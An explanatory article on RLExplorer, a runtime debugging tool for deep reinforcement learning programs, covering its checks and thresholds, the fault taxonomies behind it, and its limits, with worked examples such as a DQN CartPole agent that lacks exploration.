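# RLExplorer, a tool for finding faults in deep reinforcement learning training

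## Why faults in reinforcement learning training go unnoticed, and who built RLExplorer

RLExplorer is a debugging tool for deep reinforcement learning (DRL), a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It runs alongside a training program, records rewards, actions, network weights and other quantities, and prints a warning when they look wrong. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), a team of seven in Montréal, described it in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*. They built it mainly for silent faults, which are mistakes in a program or its settings that cause no crash or error message.

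### A CartPole agent stuck at nine

In December 2017 a developer posted a question on Stack Overflow titled "Deep Q score stuck at 9 for CartPole". CartPole is a standard beginner's problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it upright. At each step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and chooses which way to push. In *Reinforcement Learning (DQN) Tutorial*, Paszke and Towers (2017) explain that every step earns a reward of 1, and that an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends when the pole tips too far or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The score is therefore the number of steps in the episode. Their own program should reach 500 steps consistently within 600 episodes, while the Stack Overflow agent was getting nine.

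The developer was using DQN (Deep Q-Network), an algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Future reward here means the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the value in the tutorial, the return is about 8.6 if the pole will fall after nine more steps and 100 if it never falls. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy.

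Nobody can hand the network the correct Q-values, so DQN builds a learning target out of the agent's own experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The target for Q(s, a) is then

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the episode has ended, the target is r alone. Training moves the estimate towards the target. There is something circular about this, since Q appears on both sides, and with a single network every update would shift the target as well. DQN therefore uses two. It trains the main network, and a periodically refreshed copy, the target network, supplies the Q(s′, a′) values. It also keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive steps resemble each other too closely.

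The last ingredient is the exploration rate, epsilon, which is the probability that the agent takes a random action instead of the one it estimates to be best. Paszke and Towers start it at 0.9 and decay it towards 0.01.

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) uses the Stack Overflow program as its opening example and labels the fault "missing exploration". The program had no epsilon, the probability of taking a random action, so the agent always took the action its network currently rated best. An untrained network rates actions more or less arbitrarily, and an agent that pushes the cart the same way every time drops the pole in nine or ten steps. The replay buffer then fills with similar attempts, and very little in it shows what a push the other way would have earned. The accepted answer added a random action with probability 2^(−episode/30),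 so epsilon starts at 1 and halves every 30 episodes.

Every line of the original program was valid Python and ran as its author wrote it. The fault was a line that wasn't there.

### Why the usual signs mislead

Supervised learning, where a network trains on a fixed set of labelled examples, also has silent faults. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, cite studies finding that only a fraction of the faults in such programs cause crashes. They add that a disappointing accuracy is weak evidence of a fault, because it is unclear what accuracy a fault-free program would have reached on the same problem.

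DRL adds several difficulties to this. The biggest is that the training data aren't fixed, because, as Bouchoucha and colleagues stress, the agent's own behaviour generates them. An agent that explores badly never sees the states it needs to learn about. As an agent improves, it reaches new parts of the environment, which can change the correct values of states it met earlier. In CartPole, the bad policy produced bad data, which then kept the policy from improving. A developer looking at the result can't easily tell whether the problem started with the learning rule, the exploration or the environment.

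The loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, is also less informative than people expect from supervised learning. In DQN, it measures the gap between the network's estimates and targets that change during training. It can fall while the agent isn't improving, because the return of an episode that fails after nine steps is easy to predict. It can also rise as the agent improves and its episodes become longer, with higher returns.

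Chance also makes faults hard to notice, because two runs of the same program can perform very differently with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the sequence of random choices). One of the developers whom Nikanjam and colleagues surveyed complained that "performance may greatly vary from one seed to another", and another that a run sometimes fails through bad luck. Paszke and Towers advise restarting the training if it doesn't converge, which is reasonable for a correct program but won't fix a fault such as a missing epsilon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a small routine that flags an experiment as brittle when the standard deviation across seeds exceeds 30% of the mean score, but the routine can't distinguish a fault from an algorithm that is just sensitive to the seed.

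Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard the noise makes faults to detect. They trained agents with PPO, another DRL algorithm, on four simulated control tasks and corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training code with stale observations, zeroed rewards and skipped steps. Unless they corrupted every value, checking the learning curve for a minimum improvement exposed at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing the final return with ten fault-free seeds exposed at most 21%. On the Pendulum task, a single corrupted value moved the final return by a median of 15 points, while the standard deviation between fault-free seeds was 11. When they zeroed every reward, the logged return was 0, the best possible score on Pendulum, while the agents' true scores lay between −1196 and −1639.

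Most of these faults did little damage, however. Of the 728 corrupted runs that passed both tests, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. So the study is mainly about faults that go unnoticed because the agent still learns, whereas the CartPole developer knew that something was wrong. For that developer, the study shows only that a reward curve, good or bad, is weak evidence of whether the program that produced it is correct.

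Dashboards such as TensorBoard and Weights & Biases plot the quantities a program logs during training. In the CartPole case, they would have shown a flat line at nine and some sort of loss curve. The user still has to decide what else to log, know what a healthy curve looks like for that algorithm at that stage of training, and trace an odd curve back to a line of code. Ben Braiek and Khomh similarly complained that visual tools for supervised learning require expertise, that it is hard to choose a few plots worth watching, and that the plots are of little use for automatically catching regressions after a program changes. According to Bouchoucha and colleagues, newcomers who rely on ready-made frameworks know little about debugging, and experts resort to trial and error guided by intuition.

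### What the Montréal group had already built

Automating that last step, from odd curve to cause, first required knowing which faults people make. Nikanjam and colleagues examined 329 Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer and 432 closed issues from the GitHub pages of four DRL frameworks. They excluded faults in the frameworks themselves, ordinary programming errors and cases where the cause stayed unclear, then sorted the remaining 27 faults into 11 types. They also asked 210 DRL practitioners whether they had encountered each type, and 19 replied.

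| Fault type | What goes wrong | Had met it | Called it major and hard to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stepping | The program fails to advance the environment and collect the reward | 37% | 5% |
| Missing terminal state | The program misses or misjudges the end of an episode | 58% | 5% |
| Missing reset or close | The next episode starts from a leftover state | 63% | 0% |
| Missing exploration | The agent never tries actions it rates lower | 89% | 63% |
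| Suboptimal exploration rate | Epsilon, or its decay, has a poor value | 89% | 42% |
| Wrong update rule | The learning formula or learning rate is wrong | 89% | 32% |
| Suboptimal update frequency | The program refreshes a network too often or too rarely | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong network update | The program updates the wrong network, or none | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong gradients | The program computes gradients incorrectly | 68% | 16% |
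| Wrong output | The output layer does not fit the task | 47% | 5% |
| Wrong output activation | The last layer squeezes values into the wrong range | 58% | 0% |

The missing epsilon is a very typical DRL fault. The percentages are rough, though, because 27 faults across 11 types average fewer than three per type, and the survey received only 19 replies.

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) built a later taxonomy from 2,787 posts and kept only six of the 11 fault types in Nikanjam and colleagues' taxonomy. They argue that the earlier work concerns people writing an algorithm from scratch, whereas they studied people applying reliable ready-made implementations. Some of the discarded types could not arise in a ready-made implementation, and others didn't appear in their posts. They also added a category for faults in the reward function. Three of the 19 respondents to the earlier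 survey had already raised problems with defining the task or its reward, but Nikanjam and colleagues set those aside as not directly faults in the program. Since RLExplorer started from the earlier taxonomy, it probably suits someone debugging a hand-written DQN better than someone whose reward function encourages the wrong behaviour.

The group built DRLinter alongside the taxonomy to detect faults by reading source code without running it. It parses a program into a graph whose nodes stand for parts such as the environment, the main network and the exploration step, and searches the graph for patterns that indicate a fault. For instance, it reports missing stepping if no "step" node follows the node that initialises the environment. DRLinter handled only DQN programs written with the libraries OpenAI Gym and TensorFlow. It found the planted faults in all 15 synthetic programs and 75% of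 the faults in six real ones, including the stuck CartPole agent, with no false alarms in the real programs. An analysis took under two seconds on average.

Reading the code without running it takes little effort, and it may be enough to catch a missing epsilon. But it can miss faults that show up only in a run, such as when a correct line for updating the target network sits behind a condition that is never met. Nikanjam and colleagues, who published the work in *Automated Software Engineering* in 2022, named the lack of dynamic analysis, which would catch such faults, as a limitation and left it for later.

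The group already had a dynamic tool for supervised networks, Ben Braiek and Khomh's TheDeepChecker, which tests properties that should hold before, during and after training. Khomh's slides, *Finding Bugs in Deep Learning Programs*, give some examples. A layer's weights should change from one iteration to the next, and a network should be able to memorise a tiny sample of data when regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) is switched off. RLExplorer's designers adapted TheDeepChecker's checks for the neural network inside the agent, dropped the ones that need labels or accuracy, and wrote new ones for the reinforcement learning around that network.

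### In what sense it was the first

Bouchoucha and colleagues call RLExplorer "the first fault diagnosis approach for DRL systems", which sounds odd because DRLinter had been reporting DRL faults for years and Nikanjam is an author of both papers. They considered DRLinter as a baseline for their experiment with developers but rejected it because a static tool cannot examine behaviour at run time. They still left it out of their review of related work and concluded that no study had proposed fault diagnosis for DRL.

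The claim to be first makes sense if "diagnosis" means noticing a symptom in a running agent (a measurable oddity in training that a fault may produce) and reasoning back to a likely cause. It doesn't hold under a looser definition, because DRLinter also reported the type of fault it found and the component containing it. "First to diagnose DRL faults from training behaviour" would be safer wording, though even that depends on the paper's own survey of the literature.

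### The team

Researchers in software engineering and reinforcement learning built RLExplorer together. Foutse Khomh is a professor of software engineering at Polytechnique Montréal, where he leads the SWAT team on software analytics, according to the university's *Directory of Experts*. Amin Nikanjam worked in the same group. Rached Bouchoucha and Ahmed Haj Yahmed, who contributed equally to the paper, had published with Khomh on the reliability of machine learning software, including a 2023 method for helping DRL systems recover when their environment changes. Darshan Patil, Janarthanan Rajendran and Sarath Chandar came from reinforcement learning research.

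Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and Chandar list both Polytechnique and Mila, the Montréal machine learning research institute, as their affiliations on the paper. Patil and Rajendran list Mila and the Université de Montréal, and Khomh and Nikanjam list only Polytechnique.

According to Polytechnique Montréal's *Master's thesis presentation* (2023), Bouchoucha presented a master's thesis, *Quality Assurance in Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications*, on 25 August 2023, with Khomh as research director. The RLExplorer paper appeared at the IEEE International Conference on Software Maintenance and Evolution (ICSME) in Flagstaff, Arizona, in October 2024.

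The software engineers have argued publicly for tools of this kind. In an article for IVADO, a Montréal institute for data science, Nikanjam wrote that faulty machine learning programs can have "potentially catastrophic consequences" and that the teams who write them need efficient ways to detect faults. He was describing a static checker for supervised networks, and he listed reinforcement learning and dynamic analysis among the next steps. In his January 2026 slides for *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, Khomh still lists coding errors as a threat to a trustworthy system, alongside problems in the data and the model. In earlier slides, headed "DL programs can be faulty!", he argues mostly from cost. He says that catching a defect early saves rework, and that catching it during training costs less than testing the finished model, though it adds "some overhead" to training.

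## Setting up RLExplorer and what it checks during training

A developer attaches RLExplorer to a program that already runs, such as the CartPole agent stuck at nine steps. The three phases of using it are configuration, execution and logging.

### From configuration to warning

In the configuration phase, the developer chooses which checks to run, how often to run them and what thresholds to apply. Each check tests the recorded training data for one symptom and has default settings. Not every check suits every program. For example, REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the agent's action probabilities directly, has no target network, so its users would leave out the checks on target networks. Running the checks less often reduces the slowdown, which averaged 16% in the team's own tests.

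In the execution phase, the agent trains as usual while RLExplorer collects rewards, states, actions and weights automatically. The developer has to pass in epsilon, because the tool can't tell which of the developer's variables holds it. Some checks also need the target network's update period, the highest reward an episode can earn or the maximum number of steps. The CartPole developer had no epsilon to pass, and looking for one might alone have revealed the fault.

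RLExplorer distributes this data using a common software design called the observer pattern. The part of a program that holds some data keeps a list of subscribers and notifies them whenever the data change. The exploration checks subscribe to epsilon, and the agent checks subscribe to the two networks. The training loop doesn't have to call each check by name, so a developer can turn off a check or add a custom one without rewriting the loop.

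RLExplorer runs some checks throughout training and others only in the first or last 20% of episodes, because behavior that is healthy early on can be a symptom of a fault later. For instance, an agent should behave erratically while it explores, but not at the end of training. In a run of 600 episodes, the early checks cover the first 120 and the late ones the last 120. A developer who stops a bad run halfway never sees the results of the late checks. The 20% mark is only a rough guide to when exploration stops, since epsilon may reach its minimum well before or after it.

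In the logging phase, RLExplorer warns of each symptom it detects and explains the likely fault, the relevant theory and possible remedies. It also draws live plots of the agent's epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from having seen too little data), the standard deviation of its rewards, and the KL divergence between its outputs before and after an update.

### The checks and their default thresholds

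RLExplorer has 24 checks for the reinforcement learning part of a program, divided among eight components. The conditions below should produce a warning.

| Component | Symptom | Condition for a warning | Default threshold | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Abnormal action entropy | Entropy rises | Fitted slope above 0.1 | First 20% |
| Actions | Abnormal action entropy | Entropy stagnates | Printed as fitted slope above 0.1 | First 20% |
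| Actions | Abnormal action entropy | Entropy changes fast | Same method as for epsilon (0.22) | Last 20% |
| Actions | Abnormal action entropy | Entropy fluctuates | Same method as for early reward spread (0.1) | Throughout |
| Actions | Action stagnation | The agent repeats an action within an episode | More than 10 | Throughout |
| Actions | Action stagnation | Two successive action sequences contain identical actions | More than 10 | Throughout |
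| Actions | High epistemic uncertainty | The network's outputs vary widely under dropout | Average standard deviation above 0.5 | Throughout |
| Agent | Wrong network update | The target network does not receive the main network's parameters when an update is due | Parameters do not match | Throughout |
| Agent | Wrong network update | The two networks are identical between updates | Parameters match | Throughout |
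| Agent | Wrong network update | Action probabilities do not come from the main network | Outputs do not match | Throughout |
| Agent | High KL divergence | Outputs on the same batch change too much between successive updates | Above 0.1 | Throughout |
| Environment | Faulty environment design | The environment produces invalid or infinite values | Any | First 20% |
| Environment | Faulty environment design | Rewards are not normalised | No figure given | First 20% |
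| Environment | Faulty environment design | Random actions easily earn the maximum reward | The episode's maximum reward | First 20% |
| Exploration | Suboptimal exploration rate | The curve fitted to epsilon is not strictly monotonic | None needed | Throughout |
| Exploration | Suboptimal exploration rate | Epsilon changes too fast | Second derivative above 0.22 | Throughout |
| Reward | Abnormal reward | The reward spread stagnates | Error around the fitted line below 0.1 | First 20% |
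| Reward | Abnormal reward | The reward spread fluctuates | Fitted slope above 0.25 | Last 20% |
| Reward | Abnormal reward | The agent is stuck at a low reward | No figure given | Last 20% |
| Steps | Early end of episodes | Episodes reach the step limit while the average reward is low | For example, below 10% of the maximum reward | Last 20% |
| States | Unnormalised observations | Observations fall outside the expected range | −10 to 10 | First 20% |
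| States | Repeated states | The same states recur within an episode | Identical states | Last 20% |
| States | Repeated states | Successive episodes follow the same states | Identical states | Last 20% |
| Q-targets | Wrong calculation | The program's targets differ from recalculated ones | Values do not match | Throughout |

The timing of the uncertainty check is an inference, because the paper's list of checks that run throughout training omits it and includes one action check twice, apparently by mistake.

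Several of the rules fit a line to recent values by least squares. The slope of the line measures the trend, and the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between the values and the line, measures how much the values fluctuate around it.

Action entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over its actions. It is calculated as −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each action. With two actions, entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when both are equally likely, and falls to about 0.06 when the agent takes one of them 99% of the time. It should decline as the agent learns which actions are better. The *Debugging RL* checklist from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, recommends looking at whether entropy converges too quickly or too slowly, or changes drastically. RLExplorer uses numerical criteria for this instead of relying on the user's judgement.

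Some of the paper's numbers for entropy can't be used as printed. The paper gives the same condition, a slope above 0.1, for both rising and stagnating entropy. Stagnation should mean a slope near zero, so one of the inequality signs is probably wrong. The threshold also seems high for rising entropy. If the slope is per recorded value, a slope of 0.1 would take entropy in a two-action task from zero to its maximum in seven values.

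The limit of 10 repeated actions must refer to repetitions in a row, because any CartPole episode longer than 20 steps contains one of the two pushes at least 11 times. The stuck agent would probably not exceed this limit, because its episodes end before it can repeat a push more than ten times. RLExplorer's other checks did catch that program, reporting abnormal entropy and high epistemic uncertainty as well as the missing exploration.

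RLExplorer estimates epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. It feeds the same input through the network several times, switching off random parts each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. A network that has learned a state well should give similar outputs each time. The default limit is an average standard deviation of 0.5, and how strict that is depends heavily on the scale of the outputs. A variation of 0.5 is very small for a Q-value near 100, which a successful CartPole agent should reach, but very large for a Q-value near 1. If the outputs were probabilities, their standard deviation could barely exceed 0.5.

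The checks on environments and states look for badly scaled or invalid data. The range of −10 to 10 for observations and the advice to normalise rewards both come from Andy Jones's guide *Debugging Reinforcement Learning Systems*. CartPole's four observation values normally stay within that range without scaling. Feeding a network raw screen pixels, with values from 0 to 255, would trigger a warning.

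The reward checks use the standard deviation of accumulated rewards over a window of successive episodes. Bouchoucha and colleagues expect this spread to be high and erratic at first and then to fall. CartPole doesn't quite follow this pattern. The pole usually falls within a few dozen steps under random pushes, and scores vary most when the agent has half learned the task. The early check should still be useful, because an agent that always fails after eight, nine or ten steps has an almost constant reward spread, so the error around the fitted line may well stay below 0.1. But the error would also be below 0.1 if the spread declined very smoothly, even though a decline is expected.

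The step check looks for a step limit that ends episodes before the agent can accomplish anything. The suggested cutoff of 10% of the maximum reward works for CartPole, where it means a score of 50. But the best possible score in Pendulum is 0, so the cutoff is also 0, and even a very good agent would fall below it. Anyone training on a task with negative rewards has to change this setting.

The agent checks on network updates are more exact. When the target network is due for a refresh, its parameters should match those of the main network. Between refreshes the two should differ, because the main network keeps learning. These checks suit only programs that copy the whole network at intervals. Some DQN programs blend a small fraction of the main network's parameters into the target network at every step, and they would fail the matching test even when correct.

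The Q-target check recalculates the learning targets and compares them with the program's own. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the target network gives the final state a value of 8. The correct target is 1, since there is no future reward to add, but a program that ignores the end of the episode will compute 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92. The formula the paper cites for this check is the general definition of a Q-value as an expected return, which can't be calculated from a single step, so the check presumably uses the DQN target. Variants such as double DQN, in which the main network picks the next action and the target network evaluates it, have a different correct target. Their users need to know which formula the code applies before trusting a warning.

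### When a policy changes too much in one update

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. RLExplorer feeds the same batch of inputs to the agent before and after an update, so any difference comes from the change in the network and not from new data. If p is the old probability of each action and q the new one, the divergence is

KL = Σ p ln(p/q).

Suppose an agent in some state is equally likely to push left or right, and an update changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. That exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the developer would get a warning if the rest of the batch changed as much. A change to (0.6, 0.4) gives a divergence of only about 0.02, which wouldn't trigger a warning. From (0.5, 0.5), an update can raise one action's probability to about 0.71 before the divergence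 crosses the threshold.

A change of the same number of percentage points has a larger effect on the result when one action's probability is already close to 1. Moving from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.99, 0.01) gives 0.14, which is over the limit, although the shift is only nine points. Whether this shift triggers a warning also depends on the order of the two distributions, which the rule in the paper doesn't specify. With the new policy as p and the old one as q, the result is 0.07 and there is no warning.

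DQN needs an additional step because its network outputs Q-values, not probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value. Under softmax, the probabilities change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) when the gap between two Q-values grows from 0 to about 1.4. Whether that is a dramatic change depends on the task. If returns are around 100, it is small, and a healthy agent could make it often. The threshold is easier to interpret for algorithms such as REINFORCE, whose networks output probabilities directly.

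### How fast is too fast for epsilon?

An epsilon that falls too quickly leaves the agent exploiting what little it knows. RLExplorer's test for this uses the second derivative of epsilon, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and warns if it exceeds 0.22. Take a schedule that starts at 0.9 and decays exponentially towards 0.05:

ε(t) = 0.05 + 0.85 e^(−t/τ).

Here t is the number of epsilon values, or samples, that the tool has received, and the time constant τ is the number of samples it takes for epsilon's distance from 0.05 to shrink to 37% of its earlier value. The second derivative, (0.85/τ²) e^(−t/τ), is largest at t = 0, where it equals 0.85/τ². This exceeds 0.22 only if τ is below √(0.85/0.22), or about 1.97 samples.

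With a time constant τ of 1.97 samples, epsilon decays extremely fast, falling from 0.9 to 0.56 after one sample, 0.36 after two and 0.12 after five. If the code estimates the derivative from differences between neighbouring samples, as programs usually do, the decay may have to be even faster. With the simplest such estimate, τ has to be below 1.4.

Whether the tool warns therefore depends as much on how often it receives epsilon as on the schedule itself. With a time constant of 1,000 training steps, sampling epsilon at every step gives a second derivative that peaks at 0.00000085, hundreds of thousands of times below the threshold. Sampling every 100 steps raises the peak to 0.0085, still far below the threshold. Sampling every 1,000 steps raises it to 0.85, and the same schedule triggers a warning.

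Rescaling the values before the test would also change the result, but the published rule doesn't mention it. Stretching epsilon to cover the full range from 0 to 1 would only raise the limit on τ from 1.97 to 2.13 samples. Measuring time as a fraction of the whole run would matter much more, because the check would then flag any exponential schedule of this form that falls below about 0.56 by the end of training, which includes nearly every sensible one. RLExplorer did correctly diagnose a Stack Overflow program for the video game Pong whose epsilon decayed too quickly. The code may sample epsilon sparsely or rescale it in some intermediate way, or the decay in that program may have been extreme. Anyone relying on this check would need to look up the calculation in the code and work out the limit for their own schedule.

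The result of the check also depends on the shape of the schedule. A linear decay has a second derivative of zero until it reaches its minimum, so it would not trigger the check unless it fell from 0.9 to 0.05 within about three samples.

The other exploration check fits a curve to epsilon and warns if the curve isn't strictly monotonic, meaning always falling or always rising. A straight line fails only if it's flat, so if the fitted curve is a line, the check would warn about a constant epsilon but not about one that rises throughout training, which is a more obvious mistake.

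### Checks on the neural network

RLExplorer also examines the neural network inside the agent, using routines adapted from Ben Braiek and Khomh's TheDeepChecker. These routines check weights, biases, activations, gradients, loss and the network's ability to fit data. The paper's main table omits them for lack of space.

These routines look for problems that can occur in any neural network. Badly chosen starting weights, for example, can make learning slow or unstable. A unit whose output, called its activation, is always zero contributes nothing to the network. Gradients determine how far and in which direction each weight moves in an update. If they shrink towards zero, learning stalls, and if they grow without limit, the weights can become invalid numbers.

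The loss checks require caution because a rising loss doesn't always mean the agent is failing. The fitting check avoids this problem if it uses a small batch with fixed targets. Failing that check suggests a fault in the network itself, regardless of how the agent explores.

### Where the defaults come from

Bouchoucha and colleagues took some default values from earlier work, chiefly Jones's guide and TheDeepChecker. They set others by trial and error on several algorithms and environments, and consulted DRL experts to validate them. They believe the defaults generalise satisfactorily across problems but acknowledge that they may fail in some circumstances, so users can change them.

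That is a reasonable way to choose starting values, but it doesn't show that 0.1 or 0.22 separates healthy from faulty training in general. Several of the thresholds also depend on the task's units. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the problem essentially unchanged, but it multiplies the reward spread by 100 and a trained network's Q-values by roughly as much. The defaults are therefore most likely to suit programs that normalise their rewards and observations, as the environment and state checks recommend.

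Trying RLExplorer on a working program before using it on a faulty one is a simple precaution. PyTorch recommends validating an algorithm on small problems with known optimal returns, and the same problems can be used to calibrate RLExplorer. If a correct CartPole agent reaches 500 steps but still triggers a KL warning every few episodes, the KL threshold is too low for that program.

Readers can use the replication package (Zenodo record 7902443) to look up the network checks and the calculations that the paper leaves unclear. For practice, they can follow a public tutorial, listed on Haj Yahmed's GitHub profile (ahmedhajyahmed), that introduces DRL and then uses RLExplorer to debug an algorithm with real bugs.

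## Tracing a warning to its cause, and when the tool misleads

RLExplorer attaches a likely cause to each warning, but the developer should treat that cause as unconfirmed. Bouchoucha and colleagues took the links between symptoms and causes mostly from earlier research. Some symptoms have more than one possible cause, and some causes produce several symptoms.

| Symptom | Possible causes |
|---|---|
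| Action entropy stagnates for long | Wrong policy targets, or wrong gradients |
| Action entropy drops sharply or rises unexpectedly | The agent has stopped exploring and considers only immediate reward |
| Action entropy fluctuates severely | Learning rate too high |
| Repeated actions | A local optimum, or the "Noisy TV" problem |
| High epistemic uncertainty | Missing or poor exploration, or wrong gradients |
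| High KL divergence | New observations differ greatly from earlier ones |
| Wrong network update | Main and target networks mixed up, or a late or missing refresh |
| Invalid values from the environment | Faulty environment design, or a missing terminal state |
| Abnormal reward spread | Poor exploration rate |
| Repeated states | A local optimum that calls for more exploration |

In the Noisy TV problem, an agent that earns a bonus for unfamiliar observations gets stuck in front of something random, such as television static, which never becomes familiar.

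Poor exploration can cause at least four of these symptoms, which is probably why the CartPole agent stuck at nine steps set off warnings for missing exploration, abnormal entropy and high epistemic uncertainty. A developer can save a lot of time by listing the possible causes of each warning and looking for one that explains them all, rather than treating them as three faults. Missing exploration could explain all three warnings, whereas wrong gradients could explain the uncertainty and some kinds of abnormal entropy, but not the absence of epsilon. However, the agreement between the warnings is weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be, because all three checks use data from the same bad run.

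Fluctuating entropy is harder to trace if it's the only warning. The table gives one cause, but the team acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that various factors could make learning unstable. Candidates include a missing replay buffer and a target network that copies the main network too often.

### An order of work

Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the environment before tuning settings, and checking the logged rewards and actions before switching algorithms. For an RLExplorer user, this means starting with warnings about invalid values, network copies and Q-targets, because these point to a particular calculation. Bista also suggests running simple scripted policies. For example, if a CartPole agent that always pushes left keeps the pole up for 200 steps, the environment is wrong. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* adds that watching the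 agent can reveal bugs and exploits that learning curves don't show.

The next step is to change one suspected cause, keep everything else the same (including the number of training steps), and run the old and new versions over several seeds. Both should have RLExplorer attached, because its uncertainty check draws random numbers and may change which ones the agent gets.

If entropy is fluctuating, the developer might first halve the learning rate. If the entropy then settles and the scores rise, the learning rate was probably too high. If only the entropy settles, the change may have hidden the problem, since smaller updates reduce instability from almost any source. If neither improves, the developer should restore the old learning rate before testing the next suspect, so that the effects of the two changes don't get mixed up.

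Bista recommends pairing runs by seed, subtracting the old version's score from the new one's, and calculating a confidence interval for the average difference. This works best when runs that share a seed are similar, which often isn't the case in DRL. In Gou and Lu's experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, corrupting a single value during a run changed the final return by a median of 85 points compared with the same seed without the fault. The standard deviation between fault-free seeds was 146. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the median change was 197 and the standard deviation was 259. So even a harmless edit can change a score a lot.

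Smaller improvements take more seeds to confirm. On Pendulum, the standard deviation between seeds was 11 points, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 7 points, and a difference below roughly 15 is weak evidence of an improvement. If a CartPole agent goes from nine steps to 300 on each of three seeds, the improvement is clear without a statistical test.

### The limits the team acknowledges

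RLExplorer can raise false alarms because training is random. For example, the team says a series of low-scoring episodes might set off the check for fluctuating rewards late in training, even though the overall average is stable. They reply that the tool openly warns users that some checks may be inaccurate, and that a warning about high uncertainty or rising entropy can be valuable even if training is normal and the agent earns good rewards. The second point isn't very convincing, because a warning that is worth having whether or not anything is wrong can't help a developer decide whether something is wrong.

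Running many checks makes a false alarm more likely. If each of the 24 checks had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a healthy run, and the checks were independent, about 21% of healthy runs would produce at least one warning. At 5% per check, about 71% would. The team left a systematic analysis of false alarms to future work, so the real rates are unknown.

RLExplorer can also miss faults, as it did with two in the Stack Overflow programs. The team designed the checks for general circumstances and says they don't cover, for example, the Markov property, which is the assumption that the current state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. CartPole without its two speed readings would violate this assumption, because the pole's angle alone doesn't show which way the pole is moving. The team suggests that deeper analysis could improve some checks in later versions. RLExplorer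 also takes the reward function as given, so it cannot detect a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour.

When the cause of a warning is uncertain, RLExplorer's message gives several indications of what it might be. The user still has to do the experiments described above to identify the cause.

New algorithms may bring new kinds of fault, and the taxonomy behind the checks may become outdated, so the team lets users write their own checks. The last limit is how the tool presents warnings. Developers who tried it liked its detailed explanations and suggested steps but asked for summaries, HTML reports or a web interface, which the team lists as possible improvements. A summary that grouped warnings by shared cause would be especially useful because it would do part of the tracing for the user.

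### Custom checks and adjustable thresholds

To add a check, the user only has to program the test and then activate it. RLExplorer uses the observer pattern to deliver the data.

The built-in matching test raises a false alarm on DQN programs that blend a little of the main network into the target network at every step. A custom check could prevent this by recalculating the blend. If the fraction is 0.5%, each new target parameter should equal 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the main network's value. Another check could test whether the total reward of a CartPole episode equals its number of steps, which would immediately expose most lost or duplicated rewards. The only threshold either check needs is a small allowance for rounding.

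Most of the built-in checks need thresholds, and the team says users can change unsuitable defaults. That helps users who know a better value, but a beginner who gets a warning about fluctuating entropy can see only that raising the limit makes it disappear, which would happen whether the warning was a false alarm or a sign of a real fault. Calibrating the tool on a working program helps, but someone training the first agent on a new task may not have one. They should rely most on the exact checks and treat other warnings as a reason to look at the plots.

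Where healthy runs exist, they can be used to set the threshold. Gou and Lu flagged a run if its final return was more than three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free seeds. When each fault-free run was judged against the other nine, this rule raised one false alarm in 40. But it missed most of the faults, so a check with a known false alarm rate can still be insensitive.

### Corrupted data that look normal

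Gou and Lu's study exposes a weakness that RLExplorer probably shares, although they did not test the tool. They ran the environment and the training code as separate programs and injected 21 kinds of fault (23 on Hopper) into the data passing between them. Each fault affected one value, 1% of the values or all of them, and they ran each setting with three seeds. Without a fault, two runs with the same seed on the same machine ended with identical weights, so any difference came from the fault.

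Learning-curve tests missed most faults that affected only some of the values. Even when every value was wrong, the test for a minimum improvement caught only 33% to 48% of the runs. When each final policy was run for 50 episodes in a clean environment, 723 of the 728 undetected runs turned out to have still produced normal agents. The other five were all on Pendulum.

If an agent doesn't learn, an occasional corrupted value is unlikely to be the reason. Corrupted values matter more when comparing two algorithms, because a fault in the logged rewards of one could look like a real difference between them. For example, in one mode, version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used environment library, dropped the first reward of nearly every episode from its statistics.

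The method that worked was a step ledger. One wrapper records what the environment receives and returns, another records what the training code sends and receives, and a program compares the two records step by step. It detected every fault in 585 runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher (a simulated robot arm), and identified the first wrong value each time. It found no discrepancy in 81 runs without such a fault. On Pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time, and on Hopper the records took up about 150 MB per run.

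Gou and Lu acknowledge that the perfect score is partly true by definition, because the faults they injected are differences between the two records. The ledger can't detect errors inside the environment or in the learning algorithm, so it would not have flagged the CartPole program that lacked an epsilon.

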